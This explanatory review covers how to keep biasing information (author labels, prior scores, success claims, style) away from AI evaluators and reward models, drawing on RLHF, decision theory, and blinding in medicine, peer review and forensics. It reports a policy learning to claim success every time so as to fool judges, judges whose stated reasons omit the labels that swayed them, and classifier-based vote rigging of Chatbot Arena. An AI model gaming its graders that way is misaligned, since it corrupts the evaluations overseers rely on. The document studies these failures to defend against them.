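# Keeping Biasing Information Away from AI Evaluators and Reward Models

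## Why keep information from an evaluator?

Developers use evaluators' verdicts to train and test AI systems. An evaluator is any person or model that grades AI outputs or supplies a training signal. Its verdicts can shift with things that have little to do with quality, such as a name at the top, an earlier reviewer's mark, or the length of the answer. Blinding means withholding specific information from the evaluator until it has given its verdict. The practice is much older than AI, and *Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society* (MacCoun, 2020) reviews its use in data analysis, peer review and the screening of job applicants. Blinding needs a justification because an evaluator with less information would seem likely to make worse judgments.

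There are three kinds of evaluator. Human raters read outputs and score or compare them. Developers train a reward model on many such comparisons so that it can give any new output a numerical score. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer, pick the better of two, or pass or fail it. The model being trained or tested is usually called the policy.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set out the standard training loop, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt x and two responses, and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model r on the assumption that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

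exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)],

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. After that the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so as to raise

average r(x, y) − β × (divergence of the policy from its starting point).

The coefficient β sets how strongly training limits drift. An LLM judge can replace the raters in this loop. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that several methods now use judges' choices between responses as the training signal.

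The training loop amplifies small biases. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Take two answers of equal merit and equal starting probability, one of which contains a cue that adds half a point of reward. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the answer with the cue exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they move in that direction. An evaluator that only tests a finished model doesn't amplify the bias this way. The half point just distorts a score, though somebody may still use that score to decide what to release.

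### The information at issue

Several kinds of information can bias an evaluator. One is who produced the work, given as an author's name or a provenance label such as "written by an expert" or "generated by a language model". *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached provenance labels to answers, and in both, the LLM judges most favored answers labeled as coming from experts, followed by unspecified humans, language models, and unknown sources. Another kind is what others concluded, such as a previous reviewer's score or a statement that most readers liked answer A. A third is what will follow from the verdict, such as a statement in the prompt that a low mark will send the model back for retraining.

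Another kind of biasing information is what the graded system says about itself. This includes a closing line claiming that all tests passed, and the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which some developers hide from the graders they use in training. The remaining kind is surface features, such as length, formatting, a flattering tone, and the position of an answer in a pair. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including length, position, sycophancy and "bandwagon" (following a reported majority), and found that strong models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several. Greater capability reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers flipped 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small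 model, and 12 to 15% of those of the much stronger MiniMax models.

Whether any of these items is relevant depends on the task. In *No Peeking* (2024), a defence of blind peer review, Ballantyne and Celniker call information task-relevant when it is good evidence for answering the task's question. Length, for example, is irrelevant to whether a proof is valid, but relevant to whether a response meets a user's request for fewer than 100 words. They add that a fact can be both relevant and biasing, and give the example of a reviewer who dislikes new statistical methods. He has to know which methods a paper uses, but knowing this prejudices him.

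Lawyers call information probative to the extent that it helps to reach the right verdict, and prejudicial to the extent that it pushes the verdict further than it should. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, American judges weigh prejudice against probative value. An extraneous cue is information that should not affect the verdict at all.

### What isolation requires

Write x for the task, y for the output, z for the item to withhold and R for the evaluator's score. The evaluator is isolated from z if, for every task and output,

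R(x, y, z) = R(x, y, z′) for every z and z′.

An evaluator is isolated from a piece of information if changing that information, and nothing else, leaves the score unchanged. This is stricter than requiring the average score to stay the same. If the label "written by a human" raises half of all scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the mean does not change, but every score does. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) proves that if a prediction is invariant to a feature, the two are conditionally independent, but that conditional independence puts no bound on how badly invariance fails. An audit that finds equal average scores under two labels has therefore not established isolation.

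Deleting z from the input satisfies the equation trivially, since an evaluator that never receives z can only compute R(x, y). The trouble is that y may itself reveal z. An author has a style; a model has favourite phrases. Write y(z) for the output with whatever traces z leaves on it. Deletion does nothing to guarantee the condition that one actually wants, which is

R(x, y(z)) = R(x, y(z′)),

where y(z) and y(z′) differ in the traces of z and not in merit. The idea goes back to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which formalised the requirement that changing irrelevant parts of an input should not change a prediction, and Wang and colleagues carried it over to reward models. Fawkes gives a simple case: change an actor's name in a film review, leave the rest alone, and a program that classifies the review as positive or negative should return the same answer. The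 proviso about merit is necessary. A physicist and a schoolchild would write different explanations of black holes, and nobody wants a grader to score them alike.

Machine learning is good at finding such traces. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, point out that a postal code can stand in for race in an algorithm that never sees race. They also describe neural networks that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays but had partly learned to spot a metal token. Technicians placed the token differently at each hospital, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the token helped predict the disease. Human readers are less thorough at finding them, but Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies in which hiding authors' identities from reviewers succeeded only 53 to 79% of the time.

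A surface feature such as length cannot be deleted from the evaluator's input, because it is a property of the response y itself. One cannot hold y fixed and vary its length, so only the condition on y(z) is meaningful. That condition is hard to test because, as Wang and colleagues remark, it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response of length 50 that would otherwise have existed.

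### The case for showing everything

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal reasoner never loses, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds forerunners in the work of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage and in a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

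The argument is short. Let the hypotheses Hᵢ be "the output is correct" and "the output is incorrect", let the acts Aⱼ be "pass" and "fail", and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. A free observation, say of an author label, has possible outcomes Eₖ. Define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

the contribution that act j makes to expected utility in the cases where the outcome is k. A reasoner who decides without looking must choose one act for all outcomes, and gets maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). A reasoner who looks can choose afresh for each outcome, and gets Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, so looking is never worse. It is strictly better unless the best acts are the same whatever the observation turns out to be.

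The evidence does not have to be reliable. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bettor who can hear a free tip about a horse. As long as she has some opinion of how reliable the tipster is, she can discount the tip accordingly, or ignore it, so listening does her no harm.

Philosophers call the norm of using all available evidence the principle of total evidence, and it has defenders even in fields where blinding is common. Taroni, writing on forensic science, argues that using all the available information raises the expected utility of decisions and lowers the expected error of inferences. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, bases the norm on Good's proof and addresses its apparent conflict with anti-discrimination rules about information on an applicant's sex. For example, Hertwig and colleagues report that women reoffend less often than men with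 similar records, so a risk assessment blind to sex overestimates women's risk and keeps some of them in detention without improving public safety.

### Where the theorem's conditions fail

Because the proof is valid, a case for withholding information has to challenge its premises. Schwarz doubts them enough to call the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" in the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Ahmed and Salow list the premises: the observation must be free; the reasoner must update her beliefs by conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule, and know beforehand that she will; and making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of her act depends.

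Real evaluators do not update like that. They may give an item more weight than it deserves, and the theorem does not apply when they do. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by the economist Geanakoplos, which traced failures of the theorem to faults such as forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value. An evaluator that knew it was giving an item too much weight could correct for it, but evaluators seldom seem to know. The written rationales in *The Judge Who Never Admits* hardly ever mentioned the provenance label that had changed the verdict.

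The item may also come from an interested party. Good's theorem still covers this case if the evaluator conditions on the fact that this party chose to present this item. Suppose a coding system reports that its program passed a check. Correct programs pass any given check 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time, so at face value the report favours "correct" by three to one. But suppose the system ran ten independent checks and reported only one that the program passed. A faulty program passes at least one of ten with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and a correct program almost always does, so the report is almost no evidence that the program is correct. An evaluator that has no information about how the system selected its report cannot make this correction, and would often do better without the report.

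The remaining premise fails during training. When the score depends on a piece of information and the policy adapts to the score, the evaluator's use of that information changes the outputs it later grades, which in turn changes what the information indicates about them.

### The arithmetic of deference

A small model shows how much is at stake. An LLM judge gives pass or fail verdicts, and reading only the work it is right with probability a = 0.80. A label points to the right verdict with probability b = 0.55, and its errors are independent of the judge's. Judge and label then disagree in 47% of cases. In 36% the judge is right and the label wrong (0.80 × 0.45), and in 11% the label is right and the judge wrong (0.20 × 0.55). Now let the judge defer to the label in a share d = 0.40 of disagreements. Out of every hundred verdicts it spoils 14.4 that were correct and repairs 4.4 that were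 not. Its accuracy becomes

a + d(b − a) = 0.80 + 0.40 × (0.55 − 0.80) = 0.70,

and hiding the label gains ten points. The 14.4 spoiled verdicts are harmful flips, correct without the cue and wrong once it is there.

The formula holds whether or not the judge and the label are independent. Independence affects how often they disagree, but the gap between the two kinds of disagreement is always b − a. The formula does assume that the judge defers equally often when it was right and when it was wrong. A judge that deferred only when unsure would do better. For example, a judge that guesses on a fifth of the items and is right on 87.5% of the rest also has an average accuracy of 0.80. If it followed the label only on the guesses, its accuracy would rise to 0.81. The label therefore raises accuracy by one point when used perfectly, which is the gain Good's theorem describes, but lowers it by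 ten points when used carelessly.

Hiding the label lowers accuracy when b exceeds a. Ballantyne and Celniker raise this objection to their own argument. If 95% of an author's past papers are good, a reviewer who knows that he tells good papers from bad less reliably than that would do better to trust the name. With b = 0.95 and the other numbers as before, accuracy with the label is 0.86, and hiding it lowers accuracy by six points. They reply that evaluators can never know when a track record deserves this trust, since topics and teams change, standards slip after promotion, and the published record leaves out an author's failures. This reply is persuasive for journals but less so for AI grading, where a developer can measure a, b and d on a few hundred items with known answers.

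The measurement soon goes out of date if the policy can influence the label. Suppose the label is the system's own claim of success, and that before training it is right nine times in ten. With b = 0.90 the judge reaches 0.84 accuracy, so showing it the claim looks like good practice. Training then rewards outputs that claim success, and the policy learns to claim it every time. If half of its outputs are correct, b drops to 0.50 and the judge's accuracy to 0.68. The claim now only pushes the judge toward passing outputs. If the judge alone errs equally often on good and bad work, it passes 20% of incorrect outputs and 80% of correct ones without the claim, but 52% and 88% with it. The gap between these pass rates, which is all the policy can learn from, shrinks from 60 points to 36.

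The economics paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker, such as a bank or a search engine, who allocates something using data that the recipients can manipulate. Each recipient has a natural level of the data, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability. The data she sees equal the natural level plus an amount proportional to gaming ability times the weight w she puts on the data, so the data become less informative as she relies on them more.

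In the illustration, a naive decision-maker uses w = 1, the weight that fits data collected before anyone had reason to cheat. If she keeps re-estimating as behaviour changes, she may settle at w = 0.7, where the weight she uses is also the one that best fits the resulting data. The best policy is lower still, say 0.6, but she has to commit to it, because the new data collected at w = 0.6 will be best fit by 0.75, and she will be tempted to raise the weight again. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.7 adds almost no misjudged cases and makes the data meaningfully more honest.

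Frankel and Kartik's optimal weight on manipulable information is still above zero, however, so their result supports discounting such information rather than discarding it. Withholding it is a cruder approach that sets w = 0. This makes sense when the evaluator cannot hold itself to a small weight, as with an LLM judge, which cannot set how much a label in its prompt affects its verdict. It also makes sense when the policy being optimised can easily make the information worthless, as with a claim of success. The agents in their model are borrowers and websites, so applying the result to such a policy relies on an analogy, though a close one.

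### Why more verdicts do not help

Averaging many verdicts reduces random noise, but it does not remove the effect of a cue that biases every verdict in the same way. If each score is the sum of true quality, a shared bias and independent noise, averaging n verdicts divides the variance of the noise by n. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 points therefore shrinks to 1 point over a hundred verdicts, while a shared bias of 3 points stays at 3. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for reward models. More data reduces the error that comes from small samples, but it leaves a preference for length or flattery in place and may even make exploitation of that preference worse. In *Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2017) make a similar point about science as a whole, where biased studies cannot cancel out if the researchers' biases are alike.

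Nine judges like the one above, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, reach a correct majority verdict 98% of the time. If all nine see the same label, each is right with probability 0.88 when the label is right and 0.48 when it is wrong, which happens in 45% of cases. The panel's accuracy then falls to about 75%, so hiding the label raises accuracy by 23 points for the panel, compared with ten for a single judge. Adding more judges slowly lowers the panel's accuracy further, because each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right when the label is wrong. The majority verdict of a huge panel simply matches the label, which is right 55% of the time.

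This collapse happens only if d is above 0.375. Below that, a large enough panel would outvote a wrong label. But even then, collecting more verdicts does not remove the bias from their average, and training responds to averages. The incorrect output that passes 52% of the time because it claims success will still pass at that rate however many verdicts the developer collects.

Actual judges are not independent to begin with. If each is right with probability p and their errors have an average correlation ρ, then, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the variance of the mean of N votes is

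[p(1 − p) / N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which levels off at p(1 − p)ρ instead of falling to zero. Equivalently, N judges carry the information of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, and no panel gets past 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39. The nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, with a ceiling near 2.6, and across three datasets the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of what independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have scored. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, where independence would have implied practically always.

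Stronger judges can still make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built on small open-weight models, and 0.56 among three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The frontier models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The trio was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, yet it was more accurate than a mixed panel equivalent to 3.8, so the effective number of judges does not reliably predict accuracy. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 46.3% to 48.2%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from the same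 model. When a model favours one wrong answer, more samples reinforce it.

These correlations come from whatever the models have in common, probably including training data and blind spots, rather than from planted labels. A developer can do little about that except find different models. A cue in every judge's prompt adds another shared cause of error, but the developer can remove it.

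## What has blinding achieved with human evaluators?

Researchers have tested blinding on people for decades, mostly in medicine, scientific publishing and forensic science. MacCoun distinguishes two possible aims of blinding, making judgments more valid and making them fairer. Blinding can achieve one without the other, and in peer review it has mostly achieved only one.

### Clinical trials

The cleanest measurements of blinding's effect come from medicine. In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor judges how each patient fared, for example whether a wound has healed. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may expect them to do better. In some trials, blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes in the same patients, so only the assessors' knowledge differed. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies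 of such comparisons, covering 83 trials.

Medical researchers often express a treatment's effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' gave 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). If a treatment did nothing and half of all patients did badly, a ratio of 0.86 would mean unblinded assessors reported bad outcomes in 46% of treated patients. In newer data from 43 trials, the ratio was 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), which would lower that figure to 42% and make the useless treatment look worthwhile.

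Comparisons between separate blinded and unblinded trials are less trustworthy, because trials with blinded assessors may also be better run in other ways. Pitre and colleagues found a similar ratio of 0.82 across 1,579 trials, but the one study that adjusted for other differences between trials found a ratio of 1.04, which indicates no exaggeration. Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of the within-trial evidence as moderate and that of the between-trial evidence as low.

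The size of the bias probably depends on how much the assessor has to interpret. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, another review, reports a ratio of 1.01 from studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. This makes sense, since an objective outcome such as death leaves an assessor little to interpret. The newer 43-trial data show no significant link between subjectivity and bias, but 30 of those trials had highly subjective outcomes, leaving few others for comparison.

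### Peer review

A famous name can strongly affect peer review. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent one finance manuscript to many reviewers and varied only the author shown. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw the name of a Nobel laureate, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw a little-known author. Because the experiment used a single paper and nobody knows which verdict it deserved, it doesn't show that the anonymous reviewers were right.

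Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, tested blinding on 657 submissions to a computational neuroscience conference. She randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see author names or not, and gave each submission two reviewers from each group. Reviewers who saw names scored students' work about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than that of more senior applicants. Blinding cut this gap by over 60%. If the conference had used only the unblinded scores, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than more senior applicants. With only the blinded scores, the difference would have been 1 point. Blinding also reduced the advantage of applicants from top-20 universities by about 30%, though this result was borderline statistically significant. The effects on gender gaps were too noisy to interpret.

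Five years later, Uchida collected citations and publication records. The papers blinded reviewers would have chosen were about as good as those unblinded reviewers would have chosen, and she could rule out an average difference of more than five citations. Blinding therefore made the selection fairer to students without visibly lowering the quality of the papers chosen, but it didn't make reviewers better at finding good papers.

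In a second experiment at the same conference, reviewers reported what they expected of each submission. Much of the students' disadvantage came from reviewers' beliefs about things other than the paper, especially how good a talk the applicant would give. Such beliefs did not explain the universities' advantage, which Uchida considers consistent with a simple preference for prestige.

One reason for the lack of improvement is that reviewers disagree so much anyway. In Uchida's data, two reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of about 0.25, whether or not the review was blinded. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, which describes an experiment with 530 conference submissions, reports that only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both procedures and attributes part of this low overlap to noise. Ballantyne and Celniker report from the same experiment that the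 unblinded reviewers favoured senior coauthors and disfavoured Asian authors, yet predicted talk attendance and later publication no better than the blinded reviewers did.

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026), Boudreau surveys 52 published peer-review experiments and concludes more generally that interventions often change how reviewers behave while barely changing their verdicts. He also points out that these studies never observe true scientific quality. Citations are only a proxy for it, and a famous author may attract them regardless of the paper's quality.

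Blinding also leaves an author's writing style visible. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* studied anonymous research proposals and found that men and women used broad and narrow words at different rates, that this affected their scores, and that the wording reviewers liked did not predict better research. Identity leaks were less of a problem in Uchida's study. Blinded reviewers who tried to guess an author were usually wrong, and her results held when she excluded the correct guesses.

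The most famous example of blinding is the use of screens in orchestra auditions. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used audition records and found that a screen between player and jury raised women's chances of advancing and being hired. They acknowledge in the abstract that some estimates have large standard errors and that one persistent effect is in the opposite direction. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* argues that the findings were significantly overstated. A screen may well help, but the randomised experiments on reviewers are better evidence for blinding.

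### Forensic science and sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners saw prints they had already judged, along with a claim that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since examiners don't always repeat their own verdicts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias, though it calls this research "still in its infancy".

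Confessions can be withheld from fingerprint examiners, but examiners have to see the suspect's print to compare it with the trace. Seeing the print can bias how they read the trace. They reason circularly when they find the print's features in a smudged trace where they would not otherwise have seen them. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official investigation attributed the error partly to this circular reasoning, and the FBI laboratory responded by adopting a more linear procedure.

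Linear sequential unmasking addresses this by controlling the order in which examiners see things:

1. A case manager, who reads the whole file, takes out whatever the examiner does not need.
2. The examiner studies the trace alone, marks the features that look usable, and records a judgment of the trace with a level of confidence.
3. The examiner receives the suspect's sample and compares the two.
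4. Any other relevant information follows in a fixed order.
5. The examiner may revise the judgment at any stage, but logs each change and the information that prompted it. The original entry stays on file.

An expanded version covers tasks that involve no comparison. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before reading anything about the death. *Operation makalu air crash*, on identifying disaster victims from their teeth, applies the same criteria to dental records. A photograph comes before a written dental chart because it is more objective, and a dentist who already knows that the missing person had a gap between the front teeth should not check the body's front teeth for gaps.

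The log is valuable even when the final verdict is wrong, because it shows a court whether the examiner found a feature before or after seeing the suspect's print. The experiments on confessions and alibis show that context sways examiners, but they don't measure how many errors the sequence prevents. That would require comparing laboratories or examiners that use the sequence with others that don't.

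Some forensic scientists object that context makes examiners more accurate, because a confession, for example, is evidence of guilt. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises a reply by William Thompson, who modelled the process from examination to verdict. Irrelevant information can lead an examiner to declare a match on weaker similarity, which can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

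Suppose, using made-up numbers, that similarity scores average 2 for prints from the same finger and 0 for prints from different fingers, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An examiner who declares a match above 2 catches 50% of true matches and wrongly matches 2.3% of the others, so a declared match multiplies the odds that the print is the suspect's by about 22. If gruesome photographs lead the examiner to lower the threshold to 1.5, the examiner catches 69% of true matches but wrongly matches 6.7% of the others, and a declared match multiplies the odds by about 10. The jury hears "match" in both cases and has no way of knowing that the second is less than half as strong as evidence.

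An examiner's job is to judge how closely two prints agree, and a suspect's confession has no bearing on that. It does bear on guilt, which the jury decides. If the examiner is swayed by the confession, the jury will probably count it twice, once when they hear about it themselves and again through the examiner's conclusion.

### People who rate AI outputs

Labels also affect how people rate AI outputs. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) asked people to rate advertising and campaign messages written by professionals and by GPT-4. Raters who did not know the source preferred the AI's work. Naming the source narrowed the gap because the label "human expert" raised a message's ratings, while the AI label made little difference.

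The best-known blind test of language models is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began at Berkeley in 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe its method in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, a tie, or neither. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes.

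The simplest way around the blinding is to ask a model who made it. The site discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, but a model's style is harder to remove. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, collected many models' answers to chosen questions and trained simple text classifiers to identify which model wrote each answer. The classifiers were right more than 95% of the time. Someone who wanted to promote a model could use such a classifier to recognize its answers and vote for them. In the paper's simulations, about a thousand votes were enough to change a model's rank.

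A model's style can sway honest voters even when they don't recognise the model. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added answer length and the amount of formatting to the Arena's ranking formula to estimate their effects separately. Length had the largest effect, and some smaller models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking. The correction is imperfect, because a longer answer is sometimes a better one. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version Meta had released later placed around thirtieth. Blinding kept Meta's name from influencing voters but didn't protect the ranking from a model built to please them.

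An assertive tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was more assertive. Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check a claim may rely on how confident it sounds.

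Raters also prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed thousands of comparisons that a developer had collected for training, and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. That evidence is correlational, but experiments support it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss personal conflicts with AI models and found that they rated the flattering answers as higher in quality. A developer cannot withhold the biasing information in these cases, because it is the rater's own opinion. The developer could instead give the comparison to somebody with no stake in the question, or hide the part of the prompt in which the user states a view,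 if the task makes sense without it.

A suggested score influences raters much as an earlier verdict influences fingerprint examiners. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and shifted their labels strongly toward the model's. When the researchers used those labels to test language models, the models appeared to perform better because the labels partly reflected a model's opinions.

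Critiques are a harder case, because they contain evidence that a rater can check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that people reviewing code with an AI critic caught more problems than people working alone. The critic also invented bugs that could mislead reviewers, but if the critique were hidden, they would lose this help. A developer could instead borrow from forensic practice and have the rater record one verdict before seeing the critique and another after. Keeping both would let the developer count how often the critique corrected an error and how often it caused one.

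### Should blinding be the default?

Ballantyne and Celniker argue that blinding should be the default, at least in science. Under their norm of presumptive blinding, once a field has determined that some information is irrelevant to a task, evaluators should not see it unless somebody shows that hiding it has a significant downside.

They have two main reasons. The first is that evaluators can't be trusted to ignore what they have seen, even when they mean to judge only the work, as the reviewers in the Nobel laureate experiment presumably did. The second is that outsiders have more reason to trust a field that visibly guards against its own biases. This is a hypothesis, and they offer only indirect evidence for it: people have less trust in institutions they see as biased, even when the bias favours their own side.

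An author's identity sometimes matters to the task. If a laureate writes a paper repudiating her earlier work, her authorship is part of the news. An editor has to know who the authors are to catch a conflict of interest. Ballantyne and Celniker accept such cases, but argue that in most of them the identity can be withheld at first and revealed later. Reviewers can judge the laureate's arguments without her name, and the editor can check for conflicts after the blind review but before accepting the paper. Ballantyne and Celniker also recommend that reviewers see a study's results only after judging its methods, because a reviewer who dislikes a finding may start to dislike the method that produced it.

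This reply works when evaluators can get the information later. It helps less when people disagree about what the task is, because the presumption applies only after someone has decided what counts as irrelevant. Ballantyne and Celniker leave that decision to each field, but it can be contested. In one of their examples, some critics of a 2017 philosophy article on transracialism insisted that the author's race was relevant to reviewing it.

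Raters of AI outputs often have no agreed task. When asked "Which answer is better?", they cannot know whether to count a warm tone as part of the quality or ignore it as a distraction. If the developer asks which answer contains fewer factual errors, tone is irrelevant, and the developer can justify rewriting both answers in the same flat style before raters see them. But if the developer wants to know which answer people would rather receive, that rewriting would remove part of what the raters need to judge.

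## How far do labels, earlier verdicts and stated consequences sway AI judges?

LLM judges are easier to test for bias than people because a model can grade the same work twice without remembering the first time. Nearly every study in this area relies on this. Researchers collect a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of outputs, change one item in the prompt, collect the verdicts again and count how many changed. If the judge has to pick the better of two answers, they also swap the labels between the answers to cancel out any preference for whichever answer comes first. Judges sometimes change a verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the more careful studies ask each question several times and take the average or the majority.

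A shift is any difference between the two runs. It shows that the cue influences the judge, but the judge may have moved from a wrong verdict to a right one. To count harmful flips, researchers need a ground truth, such as software tests or human labels. The studies of author labels measure only shifts, while some studies of earlier verdicts can also count harmful flips.

### Labels for author and date

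LLM judges vary widely in how strongly they prefer work labelled as an expert's. *The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 pairs of Reddit answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. When the first of two factual answers was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an "unknown source", GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 44% of the time. Swapping the labels therefore changed at least 18 of the 100 verdicts, and more if some moved against the label.

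With the labels "human" and "language model" in place of "expert" and "unknown source", GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 4 points on the factual answers and 16 on the stories, and Gemini's by 6 and 22. With 100 pairs, 4 points is a net change of four verdicts, which could be chance. The shifts on the stories are less likely to be chance.

Dates had a large effect too. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted towards answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950, by 30 points for factual answers and 16 points for stories. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested six judges with labels for source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Date and education moved verdicts most. On stories, the shift towards the newer date ranged from 9 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 71 for Claude-3-Haiku.

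One could defend a judge that prefers newer factual answers, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. It is hard to think of a similar defence for preferring newer stories. These judges all date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

Both studies also recorded how often the judge mentioned the label in the short reason it gave for each verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, neither model ever did. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, mentions of the source rarely exceeded 2%. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, while most other judges stayed at or near zero. On stories, the same two models fell to 0% and 5%. Although they often mentioned the date on factual questions, their verdicts on those questions still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

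The prompt template in *The Silent Judge* puts the choice before the reason, so the model writes its reason after choosing. This makes it less surprising that the reasons don't reveal most of the labels' influence, but a developer who audits a judge by reading them will still miss it.

A study by Germani and Spitale at the University of Zurich suggests that a text's stated source can matter much more than this. In its most extreme result, agreement fell from 95% to 15% when identical text was attributed to a different source, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026).

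### Earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves studied what happens when an earlier score stays in the prompt. This can easily happen when a system keeps revising its work until a judge accepts it. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, spread over summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

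1. The judge saw the task, the text and the marking guide.
2. The prompt added that the text was a revision.
3. The prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99.

The texts stayed the same, and the prior score was random, so it contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight models still gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and their pass rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The effect was smallest for code review, at 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other tasks.

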